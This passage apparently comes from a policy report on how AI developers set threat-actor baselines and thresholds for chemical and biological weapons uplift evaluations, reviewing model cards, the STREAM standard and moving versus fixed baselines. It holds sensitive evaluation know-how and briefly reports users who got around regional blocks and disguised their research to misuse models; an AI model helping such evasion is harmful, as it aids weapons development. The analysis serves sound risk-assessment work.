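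Righetti's estimate of expected annual deaths rises from about 2,000 to 14,000, and the reviewers' median rises from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti values the increase at roughly $100 billion, enough to meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy.

Righetti chose to study very small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to help them. The report therefore excludes larger groups and states, and Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on total biological risk. A team of four with a trained specialist and $200,000 would be within the limits, but a team of six would not. The case for stopping at five people is weaker for chemical weapons, because producing and delivering a large quantity takes more organisation. An evaluator adapting the model to chemical weapons would need to add larger teams, replace the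 chance of an epidemic with estimates for scale and delivery, and assume far fewer deaths per successful attack.

Such models cannot settle how large the risk is. Righetti points out that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models. But a model that separates the actors lets readers find the assumption they disagree with, and Righetti has published an online version where they can change the inputs.

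### Reliability thresholds taken from past plots

Besides testing for material uplift, Gupta and colleagues tested whether model-assisted plans were reliable enough to work. They took their thresholds from the POICN base rates given earlier, 55% for releasing an agent and 3% for causing a hundred or more casualties. They averaged the technical experts' and operational experts' estimates separately, across all the plans that people wrote or revised with the model, and compared the lower average with the threshold.

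| Outcome | Technical experts | Operational experts | Threshold | Result for chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent released as intended | 11% | 23% | 55% | Below |
| 100 or more casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% | Above |

A score of 11% was therefore far below one threshold and well above the other. The researchers report that the chemical plans exceeded only the mass-casualty threshold. The radiological plans exceeded both of their thresholds, and the biological plans exceeded neither.

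A threshold based on past attacks is low when success has been rare. If only one of the 387 plots had caused mass casualties, the threshold would have been about 0.3%, and nearly any plan with some chance of working would have exceeded it. No biological attack in the data caused a hundred casualties, so using that cutoff would have given a threshold of zero. The researchers instead counted the four biological attacks with at least ten casualties, which gave 4%. For radiological weapons, a single case with 50 casualties gave 2%. The three mass-casualty thresholds are therefore based on different casualty counts.

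The 55% threshold has the opposite problem: it is too high. Many past plotters released an agent, though crudely and with few people hurt. A plan with an even chance of releasing an agent as intended would fall below this threshold, but few developers would find those odds reassuring. How much risk is acceptable depends on the harm an attack would cause, the number of attempts and the cost of preventing them, not on how often past plotters succeeded.

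These thresholds also measure how well people do with the model's help rather than how much the model improves their results, because the test uses only plans made with the model. If people with a search engine had produced chemical plans that also scored 11%, the model would have exceeded the mass-casualty threshold without providing any uplift. This may be close to what happened, because the technical experts' scores decided the result and the study found no technical uplift in chemistry.

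Changing the actor can decide the verdict of this kind of test before anyone has used the model. In the invented case, the expert-backed team has a 5% chance of success without the model, which is already above the 3% threshold. The state programme's 80% chance exceeds both thresholds. Novices remain below 3% even after the model triples their chance.

A level can still be useful alongside a measure of uplift, since tripling a negligible chance may not matter. Gupta and colleagues count a model as providing overall uplift only if it exceeds all their criteria, so the low mass-casualty threshold could not have decided the overall verdict by itself. But the threshold and the scores should assume the same kind of actor. POICN combines amateurs with groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State, while the plans were for one non-expert with $7,500.

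The technical experts' equal scores of 11% for release and for mass casualties are also relevant to the earlier doubt about the raters' calibration. They imply that almost every successful release would cause mass casualties, and the operational experts' averages imply that about 83% would, but the figure in the historical data is about 5%. If the technical experts were right about release and the historical figure applied afterwards, the chance of mass casualties would be only about 0.6%, which would move the chemical result from above the threshold to below it.

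Even if 5% is too low for plans with such an ambitious aim, an 11% chance of release would reach the 3% threshold only if more than a quarter of releases caused mass casualties. The result depends on whether that is plausible, which the researchers did not ask about directly.

The wording may explain part of the problem. The raters estimated the chance of dispersing an agent "in the way intended", whatever the outcome. A rater who took this to include the intended scale would give nearly the same answer to both questions. But the form did not force equal answers, because the biology experts used it too, and their technical averages were 7% for release and 2.6% for mass casualties. Asking for the chance of mass casualties *given* a successful release would have shown how likely the raters assumed a release was to cause them.

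Using the lower of the two panels' averages made no difference to the chemical verdicts, but it decided one in biology. There the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. The threshold was 4%, so averaging the two panels, which gives about 11%, would have reversed the verdict.

### Verdicts on released models

Anthropic's published determinations mostly concern the two capability levels described earlier. The higher level assumes a stronger actor. The next table gives the verdicts on four models from 2026.

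| Model | Lower level | Upper level | Stronger actor assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Safeguards already applied | Not crossed, with substantial uncertainty | Moderately resourced state programmes |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Treated as reached | Not crossed, but a close judgement | A team without world-leading specialists |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as reached | Not crossed | A team without world-leading specialists |
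| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Treated as reached | Not crossed | A team without world-leading specialists |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines the upper level as the ability to "substantially uplift moderately-resourced state programs". Elsewhere it describes the actors as "sophisticated state-level actors or teams with similar resources", which could mean much stronger actors. State programmes also vary enormously in budget. Righetti cites estimates of $30 million for South Africa's biological programme and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. A model that added nothing to the larger programme might still help the smaller one considerably.

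Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the upper threshold, but called the rule-out "less clear" than it would have liked. It said it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and of how to map a model's capabilities to the risks those actors might create, partly because of restrictions on access to information. Zhang puts this more strongly, saying that Anthropic could not confidently rule out help to such programmes, though the card does give a heavily qualified verdict.

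That verdict rests on evidence from biology. In one trial, participants with the model performed about twice as well on creative biology tasks as those without it, but experts did not broadly agree that any plan was both highly creative and likely to succeed. In another, the model still made critical errors in laboratory protocols. Anthropic ran no chemistry-specific evaluations of its own, but monitored for chemical misuse and relied on outside partners for assessments. So although the threshold formally covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the published evidence gives almost no support for a separate conclusion about chemical weapons.

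By June 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the upper threshold so that it depends on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the change may have affected the verdict on Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true under the newer wording because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. If the threshold had required only significant help to an expert-backed team,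 the same finding might have counted as crossing it, at least if the help extended to novel weapons.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic introduced safeguards in response to both thresholds even though it judged that the model had reached only the lower one. The safeguards matter more to users than the formal classification does, but outsiders cannot tell from the threshold alone what would trigger stricter safeguards next time.

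Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same classification and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic described the uplift to "threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons" as limited. This wording excludes a team that could already succeed slowly but would succeed faster or more often with the model's help. In the invented case, most of the added harm comes from such a team.

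Mythos 5.1 has the best-documented chemical input, but that input is only the panel of three experts mentioned earlier. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of the case for the upper-level verdict depends on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people tested it. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the upper level newer than one from May 2026, which involved designing RNA sequences and so supplied evidence about biology rather than chemistry.

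OpenAI's statements also focus on biology. In 2025 it warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (quoted by Righetti). Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open-weight models performed comparably. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. These findings help assess a novice's access to biological expertise. A chemical classification would need evidence that models also lower the barriers posed by materials, scale and delivery.

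### Why rule-out gets harder as the assumed actor gets stronger

Anthropic separates rule-out tests, which look for a capability that a dangerous model would need, from rule-in tests, which look for positive evidence of danger. A developer can conclude that a model is below the threshold if it fails a good rule-out test, but a pass means only that this test can no longer provide reassurance.

One set of virology tasks in the Opus 4.6 card shows the gap between the two. For the lower level, a score below 50% counted as a rule-out and a score above 80% as a rule-in, with further evaluation needed in between. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on an influenza task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 84.5% and 89%, although Opus 4.6 did better than both across Anthropic's biology tests as a whole. A single test can therefore mislead a developer about which model warrants the most concern.

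A novice needs help at nearly every stage of a project, so one remaining obstacle may be enough for a rule-out. If a novice has a 1% chance of passing a necessary stage and the model does not help with that stage, the novice's overall chance of success cannot exceed 1%, however much the model helps with the others. An evaluator who can show that such an obstacle remains does not need to test the other stages.

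A stronger actor can supply most of what the model lacks. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of success at each of four stages and a 10% chance at the fifth, given success at the earlier ones. Its overall chance is about 4%, and a model that raises only the fifth stage to 50% raises the overall chance to about 20%. To rule out serious help, the evaluator would have to show that the model does not help much at any stage where the team is weak, and those stages differ between teams.

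The same flaw in a model can also stop one actor but not another. People who tested Opus 4.6 found that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. A novice would have trouble telling them apart, but a state programme could have its specialists discard the implausible ones. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a model would be useless to experts because it is unreliable for novices.

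Representative participants are also harder to find when the actor is a state programme. Evaluators can recruit people who have taken one chemistry course, but they can't recruit a state weapons programme. Instead, they recruit individual experts for a limited time, which leaves out the programme's facilities, accumulated experience and teamwork. Even if state programmes could take part, a trial would need about 6,000 of them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 82%. Studying rare outcomes among novices also requires thousands of participants, but evaluators can at least measure novices' progress on intermediate steps.

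Stronger actors can also spend longer on the model. A novice may give up after a few poor answers, while a team with money and AI specialists can run the model thousands of times, build tools around it, or retrain it if they have the weights. A rule-out for that team has to hold after evaluators have made a comparable effort, because a week of testing shows only what can be achieved in a week.

Questions about novel weapons often have no known correct answer. Evaluators can check whether a model knows an established fact, but they need specialists to judge whether a new idea would work, and nobody can safely test it. By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests for the upper level were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on human trials and expert red-teaming instead.

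If a small panel of experts gets no decisive help from a model, that is only weak evidence that the model cannot help. If a model would give decisive help to 30% of relevant chemists, a panel of three would include none of them about 34% of the time, and a panel of ten would include none about 3% of the time. These calculations optimistically assume that the chemists are independent and recognise decisive help when they see it.

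When a rule-out fails, the developer still has to decide what to do, and Anthropic has decided differently at different times. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower level, according to a summary of its *System card*, and it applied the stronger safeguards without concluding that the model definitely had. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated its uncertain judgement about the upper level as sufficient to keep the existing safeguards. A false rule-out for state programmes might matter less if states make few attempts and gain little, or more if their attacks do far more damage. A developer using the added-harm model has to state which of these it believes.

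Under the proposal for intermediate warning levels, developers would decide which partial evidence triggers which precautions before they see the results. Chemical evaluations particularly need such a level because neither of Anthropic's thresholds describes a trained chemist and a few colleagues working on a known chemical weapon. A model could help that team substantially without changing the evidence about novices and novel weapons.

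## How baselines are reported and revised

If a developer reports only that a model gives "no meaningful uplift to low-resourced actors", nobody outside the company can check the claim. A reader needs to know the assumed actor's profile, the comparison tools, the source of any expert judgements, the decision rule and the date. The table shows these details for an invented chemical evaluation.

| Item | Invented entry | What a reader can check |
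|---|---|---|
| Actor profile | Four people, one a trained chemist, with $200,000, six months, a rented workplace and no government protection | Whether the result covers the actor they worry about |
| Comparison tools | Web search and the open-weight models available in January 2026 | How strong an alternative the model had to beat |
| Expert judgements | Four chemists, two former inspectors and two terrorism specialists, all paid by the developer | Which fields are missing, and who might have a conflict of interest |
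| Decision rule | Add safeguards if the linear average of the experts' estimates exceeds 10%, a rule set before they answered | Whether the figures support the verdict |
| Date | Profile set in March 2026, model tested in May 2026 | What has changed since |

### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public checklist for such reports. It has 28 criteria for reporting a model's results on chemical and biological question sets and similar tests. A grader gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a clear report of a bad test could earn full marks. It offers only preliminary guidance on human uplift trials.

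STREAM asks developers to state the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the model capability that would make it possible. Its sample answer describes a small group with at most a science degree and about $15,000. That covers knowledge, money and roughly the number of people, but not time or facilities, and a vaguer answer could still earn credit. Zhang would require developers to describe each actor by all six attributes in their safety policies, and to explain in every model report how the tests accounted for each one.

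STREAM asks developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, while a higher score only calls for more testing. STREAM also asks developers to say what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion and to describe any notable disagreements about the results.

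Under several criteria, developers should report how many people took the test to provide the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and what tools they could use. Poorly motivated participants score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

A developer with no human scores should explain why and offer another reference point, such as thresholds set by an expert panel or the scores of other models. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with one another can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a worrying absolute level of ability goes unnoticed because the comparison models keep getting more capable.

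STREAM counts only details that appear in the model report itself. But none of its 28 criteria requires the developer to state when it last reviewed its assumptions about the actor, so a report could satisfy all of them with a three-year-old actor profile.

### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

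Coverage also varied within and between reports. OpenAI met at least part of 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

Some omissions could change how a reader interprets a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. A reader who saw only that result would have missed o3's improvement on a harder version, where models had to find every correct answer and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

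All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so they were partly assessing whether developers shared their own priorities. However, they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so most others probably left out more. Reporting may have improved since. The review also has little on chemistry, as only one of the twelve tests or versions of tests it covers appears to include chemical questions.

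### Fixed and moving comparison baselines

Even a complete report can mislead if the tools used for comparison change from one model release to the next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares a fixed baseline, set at one date such as 2023, with a moving baseline of the tools available when each model is released.

A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose an actor has a 10% chance of success, and each of five releases raises the previous level by 5%:

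1.05⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.28

| Release | Actor's chance of success | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 10.0% | | |
| First | 10.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 11.0% | 5% | 10% |
| Third | 11.6% | 5% | 16% |
| Fourth | 12.2% | 5% | 22% |
| Fifth | 12.8% | 5% | 28% |

If the rule is to add safeguards when a model raises the chance by 20%, a developer with a fixed baseline adds them at the fourth release, while one with a moving baseline never does. After 15 such releases, the chance would have doubled without triggering the rule under the moving baseline. The releases may also come from five different companies, each of which can truthfully say that its own model added little.

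A fixed baseline can require a cautious developer to restrict a model while others release theirs. Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that gives the actor a 13% chance. The cautious developer must still restrict its fourth model, even though the actor could get more help elsewhere. The restriction then burdens legitimate users and may prevent little harm. How much harm it prevents depends on the actor, since a novice who has only used a chat website may not know how to run an open-weight model. Any comparison with other available tools should therefore include only those the assumed actor could use.

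Fixed baselines also become harder to test against. An evaluator can still run an open-weight model from 2023, because its weights haven't changed, but can't give participants the search engines and websites as they were that year. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so evaluators who use a fixed baseline may attribute a rise in threat to a model when it had other causes.

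In June 2025 the Forum's members used different baselines. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with the tools then available, which in Meta's case included other leading AI models. Anthropic used 2023 as the baseline for judging a model's capabilities before safeguards. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI left room to adjust their safeguards if competitors released similar models with weaker protection. OpenAI would do so only if it confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledged the change and still protected its models better than the competitor did.

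Anthropic's approach separates two decisions that a single baseline tends to merge. A developer can measure capability against a fixed date, so that the accumulated rise stays visible, and still consider competitors when choosing safeguards. It could also publish both comparisons:

rise since 2023 = rise from this model + rise from everything else since 2023

If the 10% starting level dates from 2023, the actor's chances have grown by 2.8 percentage points as of the fifth release, the sum of 0.6 and 2.2. The 0.6 points indicate how much one company could prevent by withholding its model. The 2.8-point total matters more to a government deciding whether to act across the industry.

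### How the Beam report uses a moving baseline

Reflection, the developer of Beam, rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam scored above the human expert reference on all four tests of biological knowledge, by between 15 and 31 percentage points. On the test about human pathogens, all 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference, and Beam ranked first. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, partly because the other models had similar abilities.

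High scores don't establish uplift, so the rating may be right. But it reflects how Beam compares with other open-weight models, and the same scores might have led to a different rating if Beam had been compared with the tools of 2023.

Reflection's human trial has the same limitation. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They had five hours, no scientific education and no laboratory. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 earned about 85% of that group's points.

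Reflection concludes that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices. The trial had no group using web search alone, so it could not measure uplift over public tools. The many scores of zero suggest that most people with this background would make no progress with either model in five hours. But ten people are too few to rule out rarer successes. If Beam enabled one novice in ten to score highly, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. The result also does not cover the science graduates in Anthropic's lower threshold.

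The published chemical evidence is thinner. It consists of Beam's 62.4% score on the 408 multiple-choice questions described earlier and a third-party evaluation that the chemistry section mentions but does not describe. In that section, Reflection specifies no threat actor and reports no human score. Reflection describes Beam's capabilities on the questions as limited, which is fair compared with the best open-weight model's 78.2%. The description seems less fair given that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's two chemists scored well below Beam, though they are a weak reference point.

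The scoring method may also have understated what Beam can do. In the biological tests, Reflection let each model reason at length before answering. For chemistry, it compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D, which gave Beam no chance to work through the question, though any user could let it do so. Reflection scored every model this way, so the ranking may be roughly right, but 62.4% is poor evidence of how much chemistry Beam could explain to someone.

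### What should trigger a revision

New capabilities are the most obvious reason to revise a baseline. If models become able to manage long projects, an actor may need fewer colleagues, and evaluators who ruled out individuals for lack of organisation would have to reconsider. A strong new open-weight model also changes the tools used for comparison, even if the developer has released nothing itself. STREAM calls for developers to predict how models will perform in the near future, and a result well above the prediction would be a natural time to review the baseline.

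New trials can replace assumptions with measurements. Suppose a trial using harmless chemistry found that a model raised trained chemists' success rate by 20 percentage points and novices' by two. A developer whose policy mentioned only novices would have good reason to add trained chemists. Results can also justify relaxing a restriction if the assumed actor gains less than experts had predicted.

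Observed misuse is evidence about who is trying to misuse AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five biological case studies in which users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

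The threat report also explains a change in which actors Anthropic's safeguards address. Safeguards on earlier models were "directed mostly" at content that might help novices recreate known biological weapons, according to the report as quoted by WDBO, a US radio station. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance for current models, which can assist with complex research. On more recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, it now restricts a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses.

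All of this concerns biology, and it gives no reason to think that trained chemists are making similar attempts or that a model would help them as much. Evaluators can still apply the reasoning to chemistry. Once a model can assist with specialist work, safeguards designed around novices may miss the people best able to use the model.

Five cases also cannot show how common such users are, because Anthropic sees only the accounts it detects and nobody monitors people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Some users may hide their location for reasons unrelated to weapons. The cases are enough to justify testing a new kind of actor. In the added-harm formula, they help estimate the number of attempts, but not how much the model raised anyone's chance of success.

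When a developer revises a baseline, readers need to separate the effect of the revision from the effect of the new model. Suppose the old actor had a 4% chance of success with an old model, and a newly defined actor has a 12% chance with a new model. The new model looks three times as dangerous. But if the new actor has a 10% chance with the old model, most of the increase came from changing the actor. Developers should run at least one older model under both baselines and publish the old definition beside the new one. Anthropic's risk report already has a section on changes to its safeguards since the previous report, and a similar section could list changes to the assumed actor.

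Zhang proposes that outside auditors check the profile whenever a developer changes the actors in its policy, and check the tests at every major model release. Zhang considers periodic renewal unnecessary because these checks would keep the record current. That seems too optimistic, since a rival's open-weight model or a new trial can make a baseline obsolete while the developer changes nothing. A yearly review would be a sensible addition. For an open-weight model such as Beam, even quickly revising the baseline cannot restrict copies people have already downloaded, which is a reason to test it against stronger actors before release.

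### Who should set the baseline

Developers know their models best and must decide whether to release them. They also have a commercial interest in the result, and McCaslin and colleagues note that developers' teams often test models under intense time pressure. A company that chooses the actor, the comparison tools and the rule can reach a favourable verdict without misreporting any result. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning about safety claims that outsiders cannot check.

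Government institutes may have classified information about the money, skills and intentions of real groups, which would make their profiles more realistic. But the public could not check that evidence, and officials who mostly study state programmes may misjudge smaller teams. Outside reviewers can be more independent, but few have both the expertise and the clearance, and a developer that selects its own reviewers may avoid the harshest ones.

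Government institutes could define a few standard actor profiles, including an expert-backed team, and review them each year. Developers would test against all of them and could add others, and outside reviewers would check that the tests matched the profiles. Results from different companies would then be comparable, and no developer could leave out a difficult actor. The profiles could be public even if the intelligence behind them stayed secret.

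Reviewers also need access before the tests are over. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a US think tank, reviewed the threat report before its release. A reviewer who sees a finished report can challenge its reasoning, but if the tests are over, it is too late to challenge the choice of actor. Zhang's proposed public registry would address this by recording each profile before the results are known, with sensitive details removed.

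### Publishing without a guide to the obstacles

Publishing some details of a baseline could help an attacker. Saying that skill, scale and secrecy all matter reveals little, because writers have discussed these obstacles publicly for decades. But a table showing that one stage stops most teams of a certain size, and that a model removes the difficulty, could help such a team decide where to spend its money.

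STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about them. The statement should be specific, because readers learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the evaluation." The reviewer could instead confirm that the experts assessed the threat actor described in the published report, that their estimates support the published range, and that the developer applied its rule as written.

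If a developer publishes its estimates for four stages and redacts the fifth, readers will guess that the fifth is the important one. It is safer to withhold the estimates for every stage in every report.

A developer can still show how uncertain the verdict is. In the earlier example, where two experts disagreed about practical skill, the developer could publish one range that applies if the disputed premise is true and another that applies if it is false, without naming the premise. Readers would then know that the verdict depends on a single unresolved question, and a cleared reviewer could say whether anyone is testing it.
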